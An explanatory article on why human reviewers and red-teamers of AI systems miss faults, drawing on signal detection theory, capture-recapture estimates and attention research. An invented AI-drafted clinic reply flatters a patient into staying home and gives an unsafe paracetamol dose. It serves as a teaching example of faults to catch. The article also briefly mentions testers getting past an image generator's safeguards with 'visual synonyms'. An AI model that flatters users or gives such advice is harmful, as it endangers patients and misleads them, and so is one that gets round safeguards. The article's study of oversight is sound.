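# What human evaluators miss when they red-team AI systems and review their outputs

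## What reviewers and red-teamers do, and where a feature can be lost

Output review and manual red-teaming are two ways people check AI systems by hand. In output review, a person reads what a system produced and rates it or reports its faults. In manual red-teaming, people write inputs meant to draw out harmful or faulty behaviour, then judge the replies. The systems are mostly large language models, which write text in answer to a request, and the chatbots and assistants that companies build on them. Developers also run automated tests, but they use human readers where no reliable test exists yet or where someone has to check what a test flagged.

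Reviewing and red-teaming both end in a report, which is usually all that anyone else learns about what the evaluator noticed. A feature can be missing from the report because the evaluator overlooked it, or because they noticed it and didn't write it down. Someone who sees only the report can't tell which happened, so it is hard to judge how good the review was or how to improve the next one.

A feature here is any property of an output that a reviewer could report, such as a false claim, a missing warning or a flattering tone. A feature need not be a fault. It also need not be a specific string of words, because a text can lack a warning even if no single passage is wrong.

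### Who does the work

Output review happens wherever somebody has to vouch for AI text before using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. Developers often assume that such a person exists. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) excludes high-risk uses in fields such as medicine and law unless a human oversees them and a domain expert validates the results. Developers also pay their own reviewers to read and rate replies.

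Red-teaming comes from military war-gaming, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 22 practitioners. A "red team" had to think like the enemy and expose the weak points in its own side's plans. Cybersecurity specialists later adopted the method to simulate break-ins.

Definitions of AI red-teaming still differ in breadth. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it broadly as a structured exercise for finding flaws, including "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, emphasizes emulating real-world attacks against complete systems. A wrong medical dose given in answer to an honest question clearly fits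 NIST's definition but fits Microsoft's only loosely.

NIST distinguishes red teams of ordinary users, teams of specialists, mixed teams, and teams in which people work alongside an AI system. Ordinary users bring their own experience and do better in large groups. *Reality Check* (2025) treats them as a complement to experts because they widen the range of risks tested. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, specialists need a deep understanding of how to probe a model for unexpected behaviour as well as subject knowledge. A pharmacist, for example, may know every safe dose but not how to get a model to recommend an unsafe one.

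The person who attacks the system may also judge its replies, or someone else may. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who do both. In a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), red-teamers attacked AI applications in three everyday scenarios, one of them meal planning, and answered a questionnaire about what happened. Annotators then reviewed the dialogues and decided whether the application had broken its rules. Someone has to review the outputs in every manual red-teaming exercise, so the mistakes people make in output review can happen there too.

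### What developers do with the reports

Developers use some reviewers' reports to train the model. Often, a reviewer reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the ones people pick. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe one widely used collection of about 38,000 human comparisons, from the AI company Anthropic, in which the raters' preferences define what counts as harmful. The choice between the two replies may be all a reviewer can report. In that case, a reviewer who picks a reply for its tone but notices a wrong number in it has no way to report the error.

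Other reports can affect whether a product is released and in what form. NIST lists deployment approval among the decisions that such testing can inform. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against sexual images in its image generator DALL-E before deploying it, because testers had got past them with "visual synonyms" (descriptions of something that merely looks like the forbidden thing). They also explain how the company can turn a tester's prompts into an automated test and run it again on later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor partly on requests from human red-teaming. A fault that no tester wrote down cannot become such a test, so later models may not be checked for it either.

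Finally, the safety reports that developers publish with new models greatly condense the findings. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), specialist teams from outside the model's development team do the manual red-teaming and pass high-level findings back to the developers. The public account of that work is one short paragraph, which includes the statement that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety. Much can be lost between a tester's notes and a paragraph like that, but this happens in editing, after the reviewer has finished, while the losses discussed here occur earlier.

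### Four stages between an output and a report

An invented case makes the path easier to follow. A patient writes to her clinic that she has had a headache since yesterday, that she is taking a flu powder for a cold, and that she would rather not come in. An AI system drafts a reply, and a member of staff has to check the draft and report any faults before it goes out:

> You have clearly thought about this more carefully than most people would, and you are right to want to manage it at home. For the headache, take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours, up to six times a day. Rest and drink plenty of water. If the headache lasts more than three days, please contact the clinic.

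The dose is too high, because twelve tablets make 6 grams a day and the usual adult limit is 4 grams. There is no warning that many flu powders also contain paracetamol, even though the patient has already mentioned that she takes one. The opening sentence is flattery that supports her wish to stay away from the clinic.

A feature reaches the report only if the reviewer reads the passage, notices the feature, judges it a fault and records it. The table shows what failure at each stage might look like.

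| The reviewer does not... | Wrong dose | Missing warning | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the passage | Skims from the greeting to the last line | Never opens the patient's own message, which mentions the powder | Starts at the medical advice |
| notice the feature | Reads "up to six times a day" without taking in the number | Reads both texts, but makes no connection between powder and tablets | Reads the sentence as a standard opening and registers nothing about it |
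| judge it a fault | Adds up twelve tablets and believes that adults may take that many | Thinks of the powder and assumes that its packet carries the warning | Registers the praise and finds it kind |
| record it | Corrects the number in the draft and tells nobody | Means to write it down, then runs out of time | Dislikes the praise, but the form has questions about accuracy and safety only |

Reviewers sometimes miss a feature while reading because they are careless. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points to a less blameworthy cause, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reviewer who has read forty drafts without finding a problem that morning is in roughly that position when the next one arrives.

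Noticing is a separate step because a reviewer can read a line without taking in what matters about it. A missing warning is harder to notice because nothing on the page points to it. The reviewer has to expect a warning and see that the text doesn't include one.

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better in specialised fields, people will need more knowledge to judge correctly how risky an output is. The dose in the draft is a simple example of why knowledge matters. "Every four hours" and "six times a day" agree with each other, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

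A feature can also be lost at the recording stage. A reviewer who corrects the dose and sends the letter without reporting the error has done right by this patient, but the developer learns nothing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the oversight of single outputs as they appear from the slower oversight in which people watch a system's behaviour over time and redesign or retrain it. An unreported correction serves the first but gives the second no information. Their definition of oversight also separates monitoring from intervening. Sterz and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that an effective overseer must know about the risk and how to avert it, but must also have the power to act, the intention to do so, and enough self-control to follow through. A reviewer can know that twelve tablets are too many and still lack the power, intention or self-control to act.

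The four stages are a simplification. A nurse who knows the limit for paracetamol may notice the number and judge it wrong at once, and a reader who doubts the dose may go back to lines they had skipped. The scheme is still useful because anyone applying it has to ask at which stage a feature was lost.

What the reviewer can record depends on the form. A checklist is a fixed list of questions or fault types that the reviewer goes through for each output. An open report is a free description of whatever the reviewer noticed. Forms often mix the two. In NIST's pilot, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unable to determine" to a fixed question about whether the application had broken its rules, while the red-teamers had space to describe harmful outcomes outside the scenario. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's testers commonly document the prompt and the reply, a category, a risk level,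 and notes on how they chose that level.

What a list covers depends on who writes it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) relates the criticism that red-teaming inside companies favours the developers' own categories of harm over those that users might name. A clinic's list could easily include dosage but omit flattery. An open report depends instead on what the reviewer thinks of, and the reviewer may not think of a missing warning.

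### Why the report does not show where the loss happened

Suppose the full report on the draft letter is "Dose too high." This shows that the dose made it through all four stages, but it doesn't show why the reviewer didn't report the warning. The reviewer might have skipped the patient's message, read it without making a connection, trusted the packet, or run out of time.

A checklist helps less with this than one might hope, because it records the reviewer's answer but not how the reviewer reached it. A reviewer who answers "No" to "Is a safety warning missing?" may never have opened the patient's message, or may have thought about the powder and decided that no warning was necessary.

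The remedy depends on which of these happened. More time may help a reviewer who skipped a text, but one with a false belief about paracetamol needs a reference book. Neither will get the flattery into the report if the form has no place to record tone. Finding the stage at which a feature was lost requires evidence from outside the report, such as a record of which texts the reviewer opened, or their answer to a direct question about the powder once they have finished.

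### Misses, false alarms and disagreements

A miss is a feature that is present in the output, and that the review exists to catch, but that is absent from the reviewer's report. The stage makes no difference: a dose that the reviewer never read and a dose that the reviewer silently corrected are both misses. The purpose of the review does make a difference. If the clinic wants a check of medical safety and nothing else, a report that passes over the praise as mere tone contains no miss on that point. (If the praise might keep a sick patient at home, it is arguably a safety matter after all, and the clinic would do well to say so in its instructions.)

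A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a reviewer reports a fault that is not there. An example is a complaint that the letter gives no advice on when to contact the clinic, when its last sentence gives that advice. Reviewers can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other, so researchers distinguish sensitivity from the reporting threshold. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones, and the reporting threshold is how much evidence that person wants before reporting a fault.

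Two reports can differ without either reviewer having made an error. Suppose two members of staff read the opening sentence and both notice the praise. One reports it because it tells the patient what she wants to hear. The other leaves it out because he considers it ordinary warmth towards someone with a headache. Their reports differ because they disagree over values.

Disagreements and some misses both arise at the judging stage, so they are easy to confuse. The reviewer who adds up twelve tablets and lets them pass has made a judgement, but anyone can check it in a reference book and find that it is wrong. There is no such reference for how warm a clinic's letters should be. The clinic could set a rule, such as banning praise for patients' medical decisions, and from then on a report that omits the opening sentence would contain a miss, even if the reviewer disagreed with the rule.

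Developers face the same task on a larger scale. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may differ about what behaviour is acceptable. After a round of testing, staff work out which findings an existing policy covers and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. NIST notes that people can also disagree about whether unequal treatment of groups is a harm, because harm presumes a baseline and they may choose different ones. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues go further and argue that red-teamers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as something fixed. That seems right about flattery but much less so about paracetamol, where the limit depends on what a liver can tolerate, regardless of the categories red-teamers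 choose.

Published reports can blur the line between a test's errors and reviewers' judgements. When automated safety tests showed Gemini 3.1 Pro doing worse than its predecessor, people at Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged outputs and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". A false positive is an error by the automated test, but "not egregious" is a judgement of severity, and another reader might disagree with it. The company doesn't give a figure for either group, so an outsider cannot tell how many flagged outputs were sound and how many had faults that the reviewers considered minor.

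## How misses are counted

To count the faults a reviewer missed, researchers need a list of the faults that were there to find. The reviewer's own report leaves out the missed ones, so researchers compile the list by other means and compare the report with it. They can plant the faults themselves, pool the findings of several reviewers, have the text reviewed a second time, or have people judge whether faults proposed by a model are real. None of these methods produces a perfect list, and errors in the list make the miss rate less accurate.

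### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a fault that the experimenter plants in a text. Suppose the clinic takes 100 letters that a pharmacist has approved, changes the dose in 50 of them, and mixes all 100 into a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer reports 30 of the 50 wrong doses, she has missed 20, and nobody needs to argue about whether the faults were real. The clinic can also seed omissions by deleting a warning. This helps because people who review AI text often record faults by highlighting the faulty words, and a missing warning leaves nothing to highlight. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that highlighting suits omissions badly in *LLMs as Span Annotators*.

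The count is exact only for the seeded faults. A wrong dose that a person typed into a finished letter may clash with the sentences around it, while a model that gets a dose wrong may write the rest of the letter to match. Reviewers might therefore catch a larger share of the seeded faults than of the natural ones. They may also read more suspiciously once they realise that every second letter contains a fault. If the pharmacist overlooked a natural fault in an approved letter, a reviewer's correct report of it counts as a false alarm.

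Even very easy checks can show that a review is failing. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel blurbs that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Each worker read ten blurbs, two of which the researchers picked as attention checks. In one of these, a hotel in Dubai offered a view across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, although they earned a bonus for passing. Many workers marked far too much, so some of those who failed had probably noticed the Hudson error but also marked text that was correct.

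### Separating sensitivity from the reporting threshold

A reviewer who reports every letter misses nothing, so a hit rate means little until someone also counts the false alarms. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, uses both rates to put numbers on sensitivity and the reporting threshold. It treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

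d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs reported. The inverse normal function, z, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average sound output and the average faulty one, in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to report and negative for one who reports readily.

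| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Reviewer B | 85% | 31% | 1.04 | −0.50 | 1.53 | −0.27 |

Reviewer A misses 40% of the faults and reviewer B only 15%, but B is no better at telling faulty letters from sound ones. B reports a fault on less evidence. Whether the clinic should prefer B depends on how common and how harmful the faults are. If 100 letters in 1,000 are faulty, B catches 25 more of them than A but also sends back 189 more sound letters. That might be worthwhile if the faults are overdoses, but not if they are typing errors. The figures don't show whether A noticed the missed faults but didn't report them. Finding out would require asking A directly after the reading (a forced-choice probe).

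Separating sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c) is most useful when somebody claims to have improved a review. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested how well analysts could tell AI-generated images from real ones before and after training. After training, d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The analysts therefore seem to have become better at the task rather than just answering "AI" more often, which was a risk because the training used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. However, recognising where an image came from is quite different from finding a fault in a letter.

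If a reviewer catches every seed, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. With this adjustment, two reviewers who catch every seed get different scores if one had more seeds to find. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 gets a hit rate of 97.6% and a z of 1.98, while one who catches 100 out of 100 gets a z of 2.58.

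Another problem is that d′ assumes equal spread for sound and faulty outputs. Faulty letters probably vary more, since some faults are glaring and others subtle. For such cases, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives the measure dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [s·z(H) − z(F)], where s is the spread of the sound outputs divided by the spread of the faulty ones. If s is 0.8, reviewer A scores 1.64 and reviewer B 1.46, so they are no longer equally sensitive. To estimate s, reviewers have to say how confident they are as well as answering yes or no, so that each level of confidence can serve as a separate threshold.

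A false-alarm rate requires a count of the chances the reviewer had to raise a false alarm. If each letter is either faulty or sound, that count is the number of sound letters. There is no such count when a reviewer lists the faults in one long letter, because the number of false complaints they could make has no limit. Researchers then usually report precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer reported. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't separate a reviewer's sensitivity to faults from their threshold for reporting them, and it still requires a reference list of the real faults.

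### Pooling the findings of several reviewers

Without seeds, that list often comes from other reviewers, and the rule for combining their findings makes a big difference. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of machine-written news summaries that three experts had checked against the original articles. In SummEval, a summary counts as faulty if any expert gave it less than full marks for consistency with the article. In QAGS-C, the experts voted on each sentence and the majority decided.

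Suppose three reviewers all perform like reviewer A and make their errors independently. If one report is enough to flag an output, they catch 94% of the faulty outputs but also flag 27% of the sound ones. A majority vote catches 65%, hardly more than one reviewer alone, and flags 3% of the sound ones. If all three have to agree, they catch only 22%. A majority vote therefore discards a fault that one expert noticed and two overlooked, and anyone who reports it later is scored as wrong.

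In the hotel study, real reviewers often disagreed about where the errors were. Two workers marked each of 496 blurbs, and Schmidtová and colleagues compared the passages they had marked. The overlap had an F1 of 0.34 for blurbs with longer source texts and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the figures fell to 0.20 and 0.11. Much of the disagreement must have come from false alarms rather than missed errors, because company experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no actual error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported.

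An unmarked text is just as ambiguous. Kasner and colleagues had crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test mark errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The workers marked nothing in 28.8% of them. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 checked the same texts and left between 4.8% (GPT-4o) and 44.2% (DeepSeek-R1) unmarked. Professional translators marked nothing in 66% of machine translations, compared with 6% to 50% for the models. Some unmarked texts will have no errors and others will have errors that were missed, so the figures alone don't show that GPT-4o is better at finding errors than a professional translator.

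The researchers judged a sample of the marks themselves. They called 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, and about 45% of the crowdworkers'. The models' correct marks overlapped with human marks by only 24%, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. So the human annotators had not marked about half of what the models correctly marked. This is reasonably good evidence that people miss real faults, although only one researcher judged each mark, and that researcher could see the model's explanation.

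### Estimating what nobody found

Pooling can't reveal a fault every reviewer missed, but the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many such faults there are. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, putting it back and counting the marked fish in the next. The capture-recapture formula is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults the two reviewers found, m is the number they both found, and N is the estimated total.

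Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12. If she also found half of all faults, her 10 are half of the total, so N is 20. The pooled list holds 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults, which leaves about 4 that neither reported. The first reviewer missed 4 of the 16 pooled faults, or 25%, but 8 of the estimated total of 20, or 40%.

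The step from "half of his faults" to "half of all faults" works only if the faults he found are no easier for her than the rest. But usually some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose the letters contain 30 faults, of which 20 are ordinary and 10 require knowledge that neither reviewer has. He finds 60% of the ordinary faults and she finds 50%, independently of each other. They still find 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 20. The estimate is too low by 10 because neither reviewer finds any of the hard faults.

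Other circumstances push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on tone, they will share few findings even if each is thorough. False alarms have the same effect, because two people rarely invent the same one, so someone has to remove them before the estimate is meaningful. If 3 of the first reviewer's 12 faults and 2 of the second's 10 were false alarms, and the 6 shared ones were real, the estimate should have been 9 × 8/6 = 12 instead of 20. In the hotel study, the two sets of workers made 176 and 154 marks on the longer descriptions, and an F1 of 0.34 corresponds to roughly 56 shared marks. The formula then gives about 480 faults, although more than half of the marks in the experts' sample weren't faults.

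### A second pass over the same text

Reviewers can also search alone first and then judge each other's findings. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI text, shows how much the second step can add. Its 44 annotators, native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, read 1,050 AI-written stories, suggestions and pieces of advice. Two annotators read each text, independently marked anything that seemed wrong, and explained why. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. The annotators then checked each other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. An error stayed on the list only if everyone who checked it agreed. One such error is in an Indonesian story that uses the scent of jasmine to stand for peace, though many Indonesian readers would associate it with funerals and spirits.

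The final list contains 7,470 errors, about seven per text. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.26 per text. Even if 2.26 is the average for each annotator and no two marks overlapped, the human marks that survived checking make up only about half of the list. The rest are errors that neither annotator reported but both accepted after a model pointed them out.

The annotators accepted between 64% and 87% of each other's marks, depending on country and language, and between 84% and 93% of the models'. They may have deferred to the models' fluent explanations, or the models may have found clearer errors. Some errors, like the jasmine, take interpretation, while others are plain mistakes of fact or grammar. People can more easily disagree about the interpretive errors, which made up 46.5% of what the annotators found, 39% of what Gemini found and 24% of what GPT-5.1 found. The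 acceptance rates don't show how much deference and clearer errors each contributed.

The design also misses errors. For the American texts, annotators rejected 36% of each other's marks, and some of those may have been real errors that the second reader didn't recognise. Nobody searched the texts for new errors in the second stage, so an error that all four first readers overlooked could not get onto the list. People with similar backgrounds are likely to overlook similar things, and most of the annotators came from university communities. Eight of the ten South Koreans were under 25, so a mistake that only an older Korean would recognise was unlikely to be listed. *JuICE* describes the list as conservative.

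### Adjudicating faults that a model proposed

Atasoy and colleagues used models to challenge the expert labels in SummEval and QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article with its summary, quoted the first unsupported passage they found, if any, and gave a reason for their verdict. When the two models and the original expert label did not all agree, two of the researchers adjudicated, up to 100 cases per dataset. They decided 141 cases in total and could see the original label and both models' reasons. Both models disagreed with the expert label in 84 of these cases, and the researchers sided with the models in 70 of those 84.

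In 27 of the 70 cases, the experts had reported a fault and the models had found none, so these were false alarms rather than misses if the adjudicators were right. The other 43 are possible misses, as are 29 more in which only one model had found a fault and the adjudicators agreed with it. In QAGS-C, where the researchers adjudicated every disputed case, the experts had passed 113 summaries as sound, and the adjudicators judged 16 of them faulty.

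Whether these are real misses depends on what persuaded the adjudicators. They upheld 94 of the 101 faults that at least one model claimed, but only 13 of the 40 that the original experts alone had reported. This may be because a fault that neither model can find usually isn't there. It may also be because the models' claims came with a quoted passage and an argument, while the experts' labels came with neither. The adjudicators had to find the faults that only the experts had reported by themselves, while reading two explanations of why the summary was fine, so they could easily have missed some too.

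GPT-5 Mini was alone in calling a summary sound in 19 cases, and the adjudicators agreed with it in one, so they did not simply defer to models. They seem to have favoured whichever side pointed to a fault and explained it, which would also fit a low threshold for reporting faults. They applied their own definitions of an unsupported claim, so some of the new faults may be details that the original experts had noticed and let pass.

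The rule for settling disagreements also helped the models a little. If the two adjudicators could not agree, a majority vote among them, the two models and the original label decided the case. When the two models agreed, they needed only one adjudicator on their side to win. But this can't explain most of the result, because the adjudicators initially disagreed in only 22 of the 141 cases.

Some of the 72 new faults are very probably real misses, since anyone can compare a quoted passage with the article. But the study doesn't show how many, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons may have influenced the adjudicators' decisions. A better test would be to give new adjudicators the same cases without the reasons. Researchers could also mix convincing explanations of nonexistent faults into the cases and count how many the adjudicators accept.

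## How the reviewer's task decides what gets noticed

Some misses happen before the reviewer has judged anything, because she never read the passage or read it without taking in what mattered. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1970s, and the task the person is doing at the time explains much of what she misses. A clinic employee checking the doses in a letter will probably notice different things from a colleague checking its tone, even if both read every word. Most of the evidence comes from studies using films, medical scans and search displays. Some concerns ordinary text, and very little concerns AI outputs.

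### A gorilla in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible but unexpected while paying attention to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999) gave the best-known demonstration in *Gorillas in our midst*. They showed people a 75-second video in which three players in white and three in black passed basketballs, and asked each viewer to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman in a gorilla suit or a tall woman with an open umbrella walked through the game, staying in view for five seconds. As soon as the video ended, viewers wrote down their counts and answered up to four questions, beginning with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

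Of the 192 viewers, 46% did not report the intruder. Only one viewer who failed to mention her in response to the vague opening question did so when the questions became more specific, so the vagueness doesn't explain the misses. Noticing her was only weakly correlated (0.15) with counting errors, which suggests that the viewers who saw her had not simply neglected their counting. Someone can do the assigned check well and still miss what lies outside it.

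The viewers' task strongly affected how many of them noticed the intruder. Of those who kept a single count of passes, 64% noticed, compared with 45% of those who had to count bounce passes and aerial passes separately. The black gorilla was noticed by 58% of viewers who followed the black team but only 27% of those who followed the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours that matched neither team, and viewers were about equally likely to notice her whichever team they followed. Half of the videos were superimposed recordings in which the figures were partly transparent, but even in the ordinary videos a third of viewers missed the intruder.

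By analogy with Simons and Chabris's experiment, a reviewer checking doses should be more likely to notice a wrong number of days in the last sentence than flattery in the first. The analogy is loose because the experiment varied the colour of moving figures, and similarity of subject matter may not affect what readers notice in the same way.

Perhaps the viewers saw the intruder and forgot her. Simons and Chabris doubt this because of an earlier experiment in which the video stopped with the umbrella woman halfway across the court. Only 7% of viewers reported her, compared with about a third of those who saw her walk all the way across, so asking sooner did not help. (Whether such viewers take in something that they cannot report is a separate question.)

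In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe tried a similar test on radiologists. They asked them to search chest scans for lung nodules and placed a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans. 83% did not report it, although the eye tracker showed that many of them had looked at it. Years of professional training had evidently not protected them, which fits the slight difference between experts and novices that Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*

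Medicine has a serious version of this problem, even if the radiologists made no mistake by missing a gorilla while looking for nodules. A doctor can miss an incidental finding, which is an abnormality of a different kind from the one she is looking for. *How did I miss that?* gives the example of a radiologist who looks for pneumonia and misses a cancer. The reviewer of the clinic's letter is in a similar position if she checks the medical facts and misses a sentence that encourages a sick patient to stay at home.

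Telling people to expect one surprise doesn't prepare them for others. In 2010 Simons made a second video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. As he recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, they watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events.

### Finding one fault and missing the next

Inattentional blindness concerns things nobody asked the person to find. People also miss things they are looking for, especially when they have just found something else they were looking for. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that radiologists have known about this effect for over 50 years. The older name, "satisfaction of search", implies that the radiologist finds one abnormality, feels satisfied and stops. Many psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses" because it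 doesn't imply a cause.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, studied the effect with semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. They made three versions of each picture, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both. Each participant saw only one version of a given picture and had an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both the 60 participants without medical training and a smaller group of working radiologists found the hard face less often when the easy one was also there. The pictures were otherwise identical, so the hard face can't have been less visible.

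A reviewer who finds the wrong dose in the clinic's letter may overlook the missing warning for at least three reasons. She may stop reading. She may read on but look for more wrong numbers. Or she may still be thinking about the dose and have less attention for the rest.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats early stopping as disproved. The main evidence is a series of studies by radiology researcher Kevin Berbaum and colleagues, which Hollingworth and colleagues review. In one, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with an added abnormality as on those without one, yet they missed more of the original abnormalities. A later study of CT scans, which show the body in many slices, gave a more complicated result. Total reading time again hardly changed, so readers had not stopped early in the obvious sense, but they spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices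 with the added abnormality and 12 seconds less on the others. A clinic that recorded only the total time its staff spent on each letter would not notice such a shift.

In the forest experiment, participants who stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face showed a larger effect. Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that stopping early is a substantial cause of the effect, at least in a task with complex images and a time limit. That seems plausible, but participants chose when to stop, and those who stopped early may have differed from the others in other ways.

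Researchers can also produce the effect by accident in their analysis. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (2020) that the common way of calculating it is biased. When they corrected for this in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant. To see how such a bias can arise, suppose a reviewer finds any given fault 70% of the time, whether or not she has found another. In letters with two faults, she will find both in 49% of cases and at least one in 91%. If a researcher takes only the letters in which she found at least one fault and calculates how often she found both, the result is 49/91, or 54%. Finding one fault appears to have lowered her detection rate from 70% to 54%, although it made no difference.

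Hollingworth and colleagues' basic comparison avoids this problem because it compares a hard face shown alone with the same face shown with others. The design would be easy to copy with AI outputs. An experimenter could give one group of reviewers a letter with only the wrong dose, another the letter with only the missing warning, and a third the letter with both. If the third group reported the missing warning less often than the second, the effect would exist for text too.

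### Faults that are rare

A reviewer's expectations also depend on how often she has found faults before. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms to the radiologists' normal work, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of all cases. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each inserted case went to just one of them. Nine months later, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

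The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found 7, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Such a pattern could mean that rarity raises people's reporting threshold and leaves their sensitivity unchanged. Evans and colleagues regard a shift in threshold as the main effect of rarity. Their own figures are less clear-cut if one puts them into the standard formulas:

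| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The threshold, c, is higher in the clinic, as expected, but sensitivity, d′, is also lower. The drop in sensitivity may be real, for instance because people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or it may be chance. The clinic's false-alarm rate comes from 50 single readings, and if there had been five false alarms instead of ten, the two sensitivities would have been almost equal.

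Evans and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the comparison. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so rarity was not the only difference. The researchers think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Laboratory work supports them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport baggage screeners and for drivers watching for road hazards.

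*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this effect. Even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind. If so, rarity matters most for faults that are hard to spot.

Some of these misses may be mistakes in recording faults that the reviewer did notice. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection*, Fleck and Mitroff attributed the effect to a motor bias. A person who has pressed the key for "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may press it again before she can stop herself. A reviewer who clicks "no problem" on draft after draft could make the same slip even when she has noticed a fault.

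If the effect extends to text, reviewers may miss a larger share of a model's faults as the model improves and its faults become rarer. The effect would also complicate the use of seeded errors, because a clinic that plants a fault in every second letter could measure a miss rate much lower than the reviewer's rate in normal work.

### What is not there

A reader might notice the wrong dose in the clinic's letter without looking for it, because it is on the page. They can't come across the missing warning by chance, because the model never wrote it.

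Experiments on visual search show a similar asymmetry. In 1985, Treisman and Souther had people look for a circle with a line through it among plain circles, and for a plain circle among circles with lines. People found the circle with the line almost at once, however many others surrounded it, but they took longer to find the plain one when there were more circles. An added line stands out, but to find the circle without one, people apparently have to check the circles a few at a time.

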